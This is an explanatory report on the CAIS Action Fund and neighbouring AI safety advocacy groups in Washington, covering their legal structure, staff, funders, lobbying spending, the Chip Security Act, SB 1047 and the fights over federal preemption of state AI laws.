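# The Center for AI Safety Action Fund among AI safety advocacy groups in Washington

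## What is the CAIS Action Fund, and which groups work alongside it?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the Action Fund) is a small American nonprofit that lobbies on artificial intelligence, mainly in Congress and on national security. It is named after the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco charity that studies the dangers of advanced AI and supports other researchers who do the same. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, heads CAIS and has also served as the Action Fund's president. Varun Krovi, a former congressional chief of staff, runs the Action Fund day to day.

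Several other groups urge American lawmakers to guard against serious harm from AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) works on a broad range of AI policy issues. Encode, once a youth organization called Encode Justice, works in state legislatures as well as in Congress. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress for strict safety laws from 2023 until it ran out of money in 2025.

### Origin and legal form

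The Action Fund was formed in July 2023, though some accounts date it to 2022. In its first tax return, which Intellispect's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Inc* reproduces, the Action Fund described itself as "having recently formed in July 2023" and as still working to obtain its tax status. Its 2024 return, available through the nonprofit data site Siviq, also lists 2023 as the year it formed. The 2022 date probably belongs to the charity, CAIS, which Cause IQ, another such site, lists as formed that year under a different taxpayer number.

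The Action Fund began lobbying within weeks. It hired Krovi in September 2023, and its federal lobbying registration took effect on September 11. On October 20, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported in Semafor that CAIS had recently registered its first federal lobbyist. The registration actually lists the Action Fund as both the lobbying organization and the client, which is usual for a group that lobbies through its own staff. The charity and the lobbying group were easy to confuse because they had the same street address and website.

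The two bodies differ in what US tax law allows them to do. CAIS is a 501(c)(3), a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, its lobbying is limited. By default, lobbying cannot be a "substantial part" of a charity's activity. A charity can choose to be judged by its spending instead, which must then stay under a sliding cap that never exceeds $1 million a year. Charities may not support or oppose candidates at all.

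The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organization, which may spend all its money on lobbying for its cause. It may also do some election work, as long as that is not its main activity. Gifts to it are not tax-deductible, as Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* notes. Many foundations, donor-advised funds and corporate matching programs cannot give to such groups, which makes fundraising harder.

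CAIS could talk to Congress on its own, but it needed a second body to lobby without limit and without risking its tax exemption as a charity. By 2024 the Action Fund was paying for outside lobbying and co-sponsoring SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

Some 501(c)(4) groups also take part in elections. ARI's president, Brad Carson, co-founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) tied to three political committees, one backing Republicans, one backing Democrats and one bipartisan, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The Action Fund reported no campaign activity in its 2024 return.

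The legal relationship between the Action Fund and CAIS is less clear. Hendrycks worked about five hours a week for the Action Fund, unpaid, in both 2023 and 2024. In its 2024 tax return, the Action Fund said it had no related organizations, but it also reported that its accounts had been audited on a consolidated basis, which normally means together with those of another entity. These answers don't necessarily conflict, because the form's test for a related organization is control, such as a shared majority of the board, and a shared president alone does not meet it. The two can safely be described as separate corporations that share a name and, at least through 2024, shared a leader.

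### Mission and staff

The Action Fund has changed how it describes its purpose. In its tax returns for 2023 and 2024, it said it promoted policies "at the federal and state levels that reduce societal-scale risks" from AI, wording close to the charity's own. On its website, it now speaks of maintaining US leadership in AI and protecting against AI-related national security threats. Its listed priorities are chip manufacturing, the security of computing power, malicious use and international cooperation. The new wording matches its recent output. Three of six statements it posted between March 2025 and March 2026 concern a single bill, the Chip Security Act.

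The CAIS Action Fund educates members of Congress as well as asking for their votes. Krovi, then its head of government relations and public policy, told a reporter in 2024 that educational campaigns build trust with lawmakers "because you are not asking them to support X bill or oppose Y bill". The remark appears in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, an article mainly about industry lobbyists who use the same approach.

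The staff has always been tiny. The Action Fund reported two employees for 2023 and four for 2024, a figure that counts everyone employed at any point in the year. Two of the lawyers who worked there have since joined Encode:

- **Nathan Calvin** was the Action Fund's full-time senior policy counsel in 2024. He had moved by some point in 2025, when OpenAI served a subpoena on him at home as Encode's general counsel. He now also directs Encode's work in the states.
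- **Brian McGrail** left later. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, in its profile *Brian McGrail*, still had him as the Action Fund's policy lead and senior counsel for an event on November 5, 2025. He is now senior policy counsel at Encode, and his portrait on Encode's website dates from June 2026, so he probably moved in the first half of that year.

These two career moves were between groups with overlapping aims, and they don't show that either group directs the other. The Action Fund did lose much of its known policy staff, though. In late 2026, the *Action Fund Team* list on its website names only Krovi, the executive director. Groups often leave junior employees and contractors off such lists, so the Action Fund may have other staff, but the list includes no successor to Calvin or McGrail.

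Hendrycks's current role at the Action Fund is less certain than Krovi's. The 2024 return, which Krovi signed in November 2025, lists Hendrycks as president. He was still executive director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the charity, in June 2026, when its *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announced the charity's new president. The same announcement launched the Frontier Security Institute, a Washington organization within CAIS that will advise the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress on advanced AI. Isaac Harris, a Navy veteran and former House committee staff member, leads it. The institute is easy to confuse with the Action Fund because their subjects are similar and their audiences overlap, but CAIS presents the institute as a source of research and analysis and does not mention lobbying.

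### The neighboring groups

Tristan Williams, a former CAIP employee, described each group's niche in a September 2025 guide for donors. Williams knew the field from the inside, but was arguing that advocacy deserved more money and admitted lacking some context. The groups' own pages from 2026 mostly match the descriptions.

Williams placed the Action Fund on the national security side of AI safety, with a focus on checking where chips are and strengthening the Commerce Department bureau that polices their export. He also saw the group as applying *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper published by CAIS on how states should handle very powerful AI. His description fits the priorities on the Action Fund's website today.

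According to Williams, ARI wanted to be the "one stop shop for AI policy in DC" and had built the biggest team working on the issue. Carson and the technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded it in late 2023, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. Carson served two terms in the House for Oklahoma and was later under secretary of the Army. He was president of the University of Tulsa when he co-founded ARI, according to Roll Call's *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026). ARI grew quickly, since tax data in Cause IQ's *Americans for Responsible Innovation* show that it had no employees at the end of 2023.

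Americans for Responsible Innovation divides its current work among protecting the public (on chatbot companions for minors, scams, and privacy), national security, and "emerging risks", by which it means the misuse or misalignment of powerful systems. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The Action Fund shares the interest in national security and some of the interest in emerging risks, but does not list child safety or privacy among its priorities.

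CAIP had the narrowest focus of the four groups and used the bluntest language. It told lawmakers that it feared human extinction, while other groups often preferred terms such as national security. Thomas Larsen was its first chief executive. Jason Green-Lowe, a later executive director, described its mission as "to directly convince Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation". With about ten staff, it held more than 406 meetings with congressional staffers in two years, by Williams's count. Williams believed that after CAIP closed, no group was both focused wholly on catastrophic risk and willing to describe it in those terms. That seems too strong if it includes PauseAI US, which also speaks plainly about such risks, but it is true of the groups that draft detailed federal legislation.

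Sneha Revanur created Encode, the oldest of these groups, in July 2020, while still in high school. She remains its president, and Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen are co-executive directors. Williams saw Encode as pursuing many different efforts, in Congress and in the states, from "more of a grassroots perspective". Its work is still that varied. Of eight recent wins that Encode claims on its website, three are state laws on frontier AI (in California, New York and Illinois), four are results in Congress, and one concerns OpenAI's corporate restructuring. The grassroots perspective is harder to see in its staff. The ten people Encode lists are mostly lawyers, policy advisers and former government staff. Seven work in Washington, and one each in San Francisco, Sacramento and Boston.

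| Group | Founded | Leaders | Staff | Risks covered | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Fund | July 2023 | Varun Krovi, executive director; Dan Hendrycks, president in the 2024 return | 4 during 2024; only Krovi on its 2026 team page | National security, above all AI chips | Congress; also California in 2024 |
| ARI | Late 2023 | Brad Carson, president; Eric Gastfriend, executive director | Largest team in the field in 2025, according to Williams | Present harms, national security, emerging risks | Mainly Congress |
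| CAIP (closed 2025) | 2023 | Thomas Larsen, then Jason Green-Lowe | About 10 in 2025 | Catastrophic risk | Congress |
| Encode | July 2020 | Sneha Revanur, president; Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen, co-executive directors | 10 in 2026 | Child safety and civil liberties through to bioweapons and loss of control | Congress and the states |

Four more organizations work in the same field. The AI Policy Network has lobbied Congress since early 2024 on the security risks of AI that matches or exceeds human ability. The Secure AI Project develops AI safety bills and promotes them in state legislatures, including California's and New York's. The Future of Life Institute, an older nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, has its own 501(c)(4) and has also funded Encode. PauseAI US, a 501(c)(3) charity according to Longterm Wiki's *Pauseai Us*, organizes local volunteers and lobbies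 for a global treaty to halt the development of AI beyond human level until it can be kept safe.

### How many people do this work?

In 2025, Green-Lowe tried to count everyone working on AI governance in the United States and arrived at 55.75 full-time advocates and 202.5 researchers, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The Action Fund had only four people in 2024, but that is a noticeable share of such a small field.

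He worked from organizations' public websites and LinkedIn. He counted people with job titles such as "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and those with titles such as "government relations associate" or "communications director" as advocates. He split managers and support staff between the two categories according to what their organization did, which is why there are fractions. He left out government employees, most professors and students, people working on technical safety, and groups devoted to recruitment or fundraising.

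Some of Green-Lowe's choices change the ratio considerably. He excluded CAIP's ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs soon; counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He also excluded the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI; counting them as researchers would raise it to about 4. The count also omits British institutes, although some of their work concerns American policy. Job titles are a crude guide to who does advocacy, since many researchers brief officials. Green-Lowe made a rough adjustment for this and still found nearly three researchers per advocate.

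He did not publish the list of names, partly because some organizations prefer not to present themselves as AI safety groups, and offered to show it only case by case. He was also raising money for an advocacy group and used the figures to argue that researchers should move into advocacy. Williams, who agreed, thought the true ratio was nearer five to one but gave no separate count. The estimate is good enough to show that advocates were few and outnumbered in 2025, but too rough to justify its decimals. It also predates CAIP's closure and McGrail's move to Encode.

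## Who pays for these groups, and how much do they spend?

Most of the publicly known money behind these groups comes from a few technology fortunes. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the Action Fund's largest known donor and has also given to CAIP and Encode. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main backers of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It has supported ARI and, until 2023, the research charity CAIS. The record has large gaps because a 501(c)(4) does not have to publish its donors' names and some funders don't list every grant.

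### Known grants

Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund collects applications, a changing group of independent assessors recommends grants, and donors such as Tallinn pay for them. The amounts below are therefore recommendations, though donors normally follow them.

| Recipient | Funder | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Fund | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Second half of 2023 | $420,000 |
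| Action Fund | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $1,621,000 and $1,000,000 |
| Action Fund | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $772,000 |
| ARI | Open Philanthropy | By September 2025 | $3,000,000 over two years |
| CAIP | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $288,000 |
| Encode | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $50,000 |
| Encode | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $516,000 |
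| Encode | Future of Life Institute | By September 2025 | Not known |
| CAIS (the charity) | Open Philanthropy | November 2022 to October 2023 | $12.5 million |
| CAIS (the charity) | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2023 to 2026 | $3.8 million to $4.2 million |

The Action Fund's four grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund list total $3.8 million, all from Tallinn. In 2023 the Action Fund had revenue of $718,870 and spent $139,139, according to Cause IQ. If the $420,000 arrived by the end of that year, it made up 58% of that revenue. The donors of the other $299,000 or so are not public.

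CAIS got its own grants from the same source, including one of $300,000 in 2024 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency that the Action Fund wants strengthened. Tallinn was therefore paying for research and lobbying on the same subject through two organizations.

Neither the Action Fund nor Encode appears in the list for 2026, even though the funder expects its main round to distribute $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its original estimate, and Moskovitz has joined Tallinn as a donor. The list may be incomplete, because the funder also planned three smaller themed rounds and warns that recent recommendations may be missing. If the Action Fund did get nothing, it has lost its biggest known source of income, which would fit with its team page now listing only one person.

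ARI's known funding comes from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation general support* describes a grant of $3 million over two years, which ARI could spend as it chose. *Center for Responsible Innovation general support*, also from Open Philanthropy, describes a second grant of the same size and length to the Center for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that does AI policy research and education. The center's name suggests that it is ARI's charitable counterpart. If so, Open Philanthropy's grants to the pair total $6 million.

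The Future of Life Institute gave Encode a grant that Williams, in the 2025 guide for donors, called "fairly large" without giving a figure. The institute can afford such grants because of a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

### Did Open Philanthropy pay for the Action Fund?

In February 2024, Politico reported that the new AI safety lobbying groups in Washington drew on Open Philanthropy money. Later accounts say that Open Philanthropy never funded CAIP or the Action Fund. Most of the conflict between these accounts comes from treating CAIS and the Action Fund as one organization.

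Open Philanthropy gave CAIS, the charity, $5.16 million in November 2022, according to its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. Another $1.43 million followed in February 2023 for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes, according to *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. CAIS received a further $4.03 million in general support in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*.

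The last payment, in October 2023, was $1.87 million. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes it as an "exit grant" meant to cover about a year of operations. When Politico's article appeared four months later, that money was probably still funding part of CAIS's operations. CAIS was also easy to confuse with the Action Fund, so a reporter could have treated the two as one organization.

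This explanation does not work for CAIP, which had no sister charity funded by Open Philanthropy. Williams searched the public grant lists in 2025 and found that ARI was the only advocacy group of this kind that Open Philanthropy had funded.

Open Philanthropy funded the Action Fund's sister charity, CAIS, but has no known grant to the Action Fund itself. It may have made one that isn't public, since grantmakers sometimes leave political work off their public lists. CAIS may also have passed on some of its Open Philanthropy money. Charities can give limited sums to lobbying groups, and Open Philanthropy described CAIS's work in 2023 as including advocacy, but no public record shows CAIS passing any of this money to the Action Fund.

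### Spending on federal lobbying

Organizations that lobby Congress or federal officials must report their spending every quarter. CAIP lobbied only through its own staff and reported $77,591 for the first quarter of 2025, according to the lobbying tracker Legis1. It still reported $74,165 for the second quarter, when it was running out of money, according to a later Legis1 summary.

The two summaries give different totals for CAIP's lifetime lobbying spending, though both are roughly half a million dollars. The earlier one lists $483,720 in nine filings since December 2023, while the later one lists $531,720 in eight filings, even though it covers an extra quarter. Subtracting the 2025 figures leaves between about $380,000 and $406,000 through the end of 2024.

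Figures for the other groups are less reliable. According to unconfirmed secondary figures, the Action Fund spent $490,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and $420,000 in 2025. Both amounts are plausible for a group with its income, and the 2024 figure would be about a fifth of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for it that year. The Action Fund can't have spent much on lobbying in 2023, because its total expenses were so low. A similar unconfirmed figure for ARI is about $2.1 million, but it is unclear what period that covers. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, so if the unconfirmed figure for the Action Fund is right, it spent a little over a quarter as much as OpenAI that year.

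One outside lobbying firm reportedly worked for both OpenAI and the Action Fund in 2024, but this has not been confirmed. Even if true, it would not show that the two clients want the same things or know each other's plans, because big lobbying firms have many clients.

The totals leave out a lot of what these groups do:

- **State work.** Federal reports are about federal lobbying, so they are a poor guide to the cost of campaigns such as the one for SB 1047 in California. This matters most for Encode.
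- **Research, events and press.** By spring 2025 CAIP had hosted 20 events, published 14 research papers and appeared in 46 news stories, by Green-Lowe's count. Much of that work can fall outside the legal definition of lobbying.
- **Elections.** Campaign spending goes to a different regulator, the Federal Election Commission.

Comparing groups is risky too, because in their federal reports some nonprofits may use the tax code's definition of lobbying, which is broader than the usual one. A group includes the fees it pays to an outside firm in its expenses and the firm reports them as income, so adding reports together can count the same money twice.

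### How CAIP ran out of money

In spring 2025, Green-Lowe warned that CAIP would have to close unless it found more money within 30 days. It did not find enough.

According to Green-Lowe, four volunteers with no political experience launched CAIP in June 2023. It hired its first professionals that winter, and much of the original team soon left. Green-Lowe had joined to work on legislation but ended up also managing the staff, recruiting and writing the grant applications, because CAIP had no fundraising director until October 2024. It reached its full staff of ten in January 2025, months before it ran out of money.

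The $288,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for CAIP in 2024 could not have supported a staff of ten. It comes to $28,800 per employee, and CAIP's reported lobbying expenses alone were about $300,000 a year. CAIP must have had other donors, but it still relied on each fundraising appeal to keep operating until the next.

When Williams began looking into why CAIP closed, he expected to find that funders opposed advocacy. He changed his mind after speaking to people who knew how the funders thought, several of whom mainly blamed CAIP. They said it had hired too quickly, which put people in jobs that did not suit them and left it short of technical expertise. CAIP's staff also disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two founding members left early. Still, nobody Williams spoke to thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

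Williams still believed that funders set the bar for advocacy too high. One of their worries was that a weak group might use up the little time congressional staffers have for AI, leaving less for a better group. Williams doubted this because a staffer who has met one group may be more willing to meet the next. He gave more weight to the worry that advocacy could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or lock in a bad law, but he pointed out that AI was becoming political anyway.

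He estimated very roughly that $20 million of the $800 million spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5%, went to direct advocacy. He was 90% confident that the share was between 1% and 15%.

CAIP's results were hard for a funder to check. Green-Lowe said that three congressional offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills, but he would not name them because that would breach Washington etiquette. None of the three bills passed. Williams admitted that nobody really knew how much difference CAIP had made.

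The grant lists suggest that CAIP's own problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended nine times as much for the Action Fund as for CAIP. Open Philanthropy was willing to give $3 million to ARI. Both funders were paying for advocacy in Washington and preferred other groups to do it. (CAIP's absence from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list tells us little, since it closed that year.)

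CAIP's blunt talk of extinction may have put some donors off, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In 2026 Tallinn and Moskovitz together gave about $1.5 million through the same fund to PauseAI Global, which is at least as blunt. By then, though, AI had advanced and donors may have become bolder.

Williams still has a point about the scarcity of funders. A group with CAIP's flaws might have survived in a field with dozens of possible funders, but so few give to advocacy that CAIP had almost no one else to ask once those few had doubts.

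### Election money in 2026

Much larger sums were raised for the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. It supports faster AI development and lighter regulation, and its funders are technology executives and investors. It and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had worked on the state's AI safety law.

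Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June 2026, after sending $10 million to each of two allied committees.

Leading the Future's main opponent is Public First Action, which ARI's Brad Carson and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart formed in 2025, after Leading the Future appeared. It supports transparency rules for frontier AI companies and export controls on advanced chips, according to the encyclopedia entry *Public First Action*. It also opposes preemption, meaning a federal law that would override state AI laws.

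Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, gave Public First Action $20 million in early 2026. Public First Action has since said it has raised $80 million in all, so Anthropic's gift equals a quarter of the total.

Anthropic executives and employees also gave much of the roughly $3.4 million that Public First PAC, the group's bipartisan super PAC, raised in the second quarter of 2026, Axios reported. The PAC had only $494,000 left at the end of June, but that understates the network's resources because the nonprofit and the two partisan committees hold their own money.

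Super PACs must name their donors, but Public First Action, a nonprofit, doesn't have to. When a nonprofit like this gives to a super PAC, the public filing may show only the nonprofit's name. Voters can see what Brockman gave to Leading the Future, but they may never learn who provided most of the other $60 million that Public First Action says it has raised. This is awkward for a group that campaigns for transparency from AI companies. People usually defend donor privacy as protection from retaliation, which could matter to someone who works at an AI company and wants it regulated. That defense is less convincing for donors who give millions, since they are most able to influence an election.

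Carson has leadership roles at both ARI and Public First Action. This does not show that ARI's grants pay for campaigns, and there is no public record that they do.

The Action Fund has no known part in this. It shares Public First Action's interest in chip export controls, but it reported no campaign activity on its 2024 tax return. CAIP, by contrast, endorsed two candidates for Congress. The Action Fund's 2026 return, not due until 2027, should show whether it stayed out of the midterms.

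## What do the groups ask for, and when do they act together?

The Action Fund mainly asks Congress to keep advanced AI chips out of China. CAIP wanted the government to license the most dangerous AI systems, while ARI and Encode seek a wide range of rules for AI companies. All four groups worked together in 2024 to support a federal AI testing body, which several large AI companies also backed. Since 2025, ARI and Encode have campaigned together against preemption, without the Action Fund.

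### The Action Fund's requests

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities* covers four subjects:

- On chip manufacturing, the Action Fund wants federal money for American factories, easier immigration for highly skilled workers and faster permits. US AI companies depend almost entirely on factories in Taiwan, which China might invade.
- On computing power, it wants stricter enforcement of export controls, a registry of the most advanced chips, and a public-private foundation to support the Bureau of Industry and Security.
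- On malicious use, it wants legal protection for whistleblowers who disclose AI security threats. It also wants "know-your-customer" reporting by companies that provide advanced models, similar to the identity checks banks make.
- On international cooperation, it wants allies to coordinate export controls and the US to lead a network of government AI safety institutes.

Much of this matches *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The Action Fund organized its advice to the Trump administration around the paper's three pillars, according to its *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*.

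Nonproliferation means keeping the means to build dangerous AI away from rogue actors, much as governments do with nuclear material. It is the basis for the export controls and chip location checks. Deterrence means discouraging rival states from destabilizing AI projects. "Superintelligence Strategy" predicts a standoff, called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power could sabotage another's bid for AI dominance. The Action Fund therefore asked for better intelligence on foreign AI projects, offensive cyber capabilities, and more reporting by AI developers. Competitiveness covers domestic chip production, immigration, and secure supplies of drones and robots. Some critics think this approach feeds rivalry with China.

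Whistleblower protection is the request that the four groups most clearly share. CAIP endorsed a Senate whistleblower bill, ARI has criticized a federal bill for lacking such protection, and Encode's Nathan Calvin counts it among measures that improve safety without adding many restrictions. It does not clearly fit the three pillars, however, and the Action Fund left it out of its summary of that advice.

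### The Chip Security Act

On its priorities page, the Action Fund also calls for "hardware-level geofencing", which would make chips unusable in unauthorized countries and so would effectively be a kill switch. The page probably dates from before June 2025, because it uses the name "AI Safety Institute", which changed that month.

In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed the Chip Security Act and stressed that location checks work "without kill switches, backdoors, or hardware changes". This is a milder request than the geofencing described on an older page of its website, because a location check reveals where a chip is but does not disable it. The older page is still up, and the Action Fund has not said that it gave up on geofencing. It may have changed its emphasis to fit what could pass, since foreign customers have good reason to avoid chips that someone else can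 turn off.

The Action Fund favors a method based on timing. A server in a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip sends back a reply that only it could have produced. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. A slow reply proves much less, because network delays can also cause it.

An August 2025 version of the Chip Security Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would give the Commerce Department one year to require location verification on covered chips before they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The bill would also require chipmakers to report possible diversion to restricted buyers and Commerce to study further security methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

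The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* says the bill leaves the choice of technology open. Data centers that are cut off from the internet could use periodic on-site audits instead. Companies, not the government, would have to prove where their chips are. Someone would still have to act on a suspicious result, and the Action Fund itself says the Bureau of Industry and Security lacks the resources to stop smuggling.

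The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. It also criticized Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for saying there was no evidence of diversion. On December 3, 2026, Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

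Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us. Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry feedback, according to the committee.

By mid-July, senators planned to put the bill into a package of amendments to the defense policy bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). That improved its chances because Congress passes a defense policy bill every year, though negotiators often drop provisions before the final vote.

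### What the other groups want

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) went much further. Its model law would have required permits for the riskiest AI systems, made developers liable for harm, and given the government emergency powers. No member of Congress is known to have introduced it. The bills CAIP endorsed were mostly far milder, and included ones on standards for synthetic DNA, computing power for researchers, and workforce training.

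The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024, was the bill closest to the Center for AI Policy's own plan. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. In the center's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, Jason Green-Lowe called it the first federal bill with "robust oversight of frontier AI systems". Congress ended its session weeks later without voting on the bill.

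ARI has many proposals and no flagship. It wants rules against algorithmic discrimination, wage manipulation, chatbots that harm children, and the copying of artists' work. It also wants audits and limits on the most advanced models. This breadth gives it many possible allies, including unions and children's groups that have little interest in chip exports.

Encode concentrates on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and has won most of these measures in the states. The Illinois law enacted in July 2026 goes beyond California's and New York's by requiring outside audits. Calvin has been less enthusiastic than CAIP about government approval before release. He stresses that developers must keep monitoring and changing their models after release.

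### Joint actions in 2024

The groups' signatures varied from one action to the next:

| Action | Action Fund | ARI | CAIP | Encode | Industry participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship of SB 1047 | Yes | No | No | Yes | None |
| NIST funding letter, April | Not known; CAIS, the charity, co-led | Co-led | Not known | Not known | BSA, a software trade group, and others |
| AI Safety Institute letter, July | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others |
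| AI Safety Institute letter, October | Not known | Co-led | Not known | Not known | ITI, a technology trade group, and others |
| Letter on pending AI bills, November | No | Yes | Organized it | Yes | SIIA, a software trade group |

SB 1047 was the most ambitious of these efforts. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. The Action Fund sponsored the bill, which in California means helping to write and promote it, along with Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, an economic policy group. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large models without considering how risky their uses were. A narrower successor, SB 53, became law in 2025. Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored that bill, this time with the Secure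 AI Project instead of the Action Fund.

In the April letter, more than 80 organizations asked Congress to approve the National Institute of Standards and Technology's $48 million request for AI work, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request* (2024). The agency, known as NIST, develops technical standards and tests. Congress never passed a regular budget for the year the request covered and mostly kept agencies at their 2024 levels, so NIST probably did not get the full increase.

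In July, 48 organizations asked Congress to write the US AI Safety Institute, a new testing body within NIST, into law. Without such a law, a later administration could close the institute or change its purpose without asking Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and ITI repeated the request in October with more than 60 participants, according to ARI's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*. Brad Carson called the legislation the most important AI policy Congress could pass that year.

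Congress did not pass it, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Action Fund had already moved away from the original idea, suggesting in its advice to the Trump administration that the institute might focus on enforcing export controls.

In CAIP's November letter, the signers asked congressional leaders to finish work on bills that committees had already approved. The bills, none of which became law, covered the AI Safety Institute, computing power for researchers, and the government's own use of AI. The letter has 11 signers, although the Center for AI Policy's *Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End* (2024) gives the number as 12.

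Meta and OpenAI signed the July letter while opposing SB 1047. The AI Safety Institute wrote voluntary standards, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed legal duties on the two companies. The long lists of signers therefore show agreement on a modest request, and Congress still did not act.

### The fight over preemption

In May 2025 a House committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. ARI and Encode signed *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter from more than 100 organizations, including unions and civil rights groups. They warned that the ban could let companies escape responsibility even for harm they could foresee. Neither the Action Fund nor CAIP, which was then running out of money, signed.

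The Senate considered a five-year compromise, but Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, turned against the version she had cosponsored. Senators then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to the Center for American Progress (2025). Supporters of preemption tried again with the annual defense bill and gave up in December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credited the defeat to an unusual alliance of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, left-wing politicians and allies of President Trump such as Steve Bannon.

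The next attempt to preempt state AI laws had support from both parties. In spring 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was negotiating a federal AI bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. ARI and Encode joined Demand Progress, Public Citizen and two other groups in petitioning Trahan not to cosponsor preemption. More than 3,800 Massachusetts voters had signed the petition when the groups announced it. According to MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, ARI also ran advertisements in the state.

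Trahan went ahead anyway, and on June 4 the two lawmakers released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how companies deploy AI. In return, the largest developers would have faced federal transparency rules and outside audits.

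Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued that this division does not work. A company that builds an app on someone else's model cannot see the training data or retrain the model, so only the developer can fix a dangerous or biased system. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) points out that California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws all regulate development.

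On June 18 more than 130 groups sent a letter opposing the draft. Demand Progress says it organized the letter (*130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). In *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, the groups wrote that companies could challenge almost any state AI law by arguing that it regulates AI development. A state with a small legal budget might give up before a court ruled. Economic Security California Action signed the letter, but ARI, Encode and the Action Fund did not.

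ARI had publicly attacked the draft two weeks earlier, so a missing signature does not imply support. The Action Fund's position is unknown. Its policy priorities do not mention preemption, and it appears to have made no public statement on the subject. In 2024 it sponsored a state bill of the kind this draft would have blocked, but it has since shifted its focus to national security.

### Leicht's case for a deal

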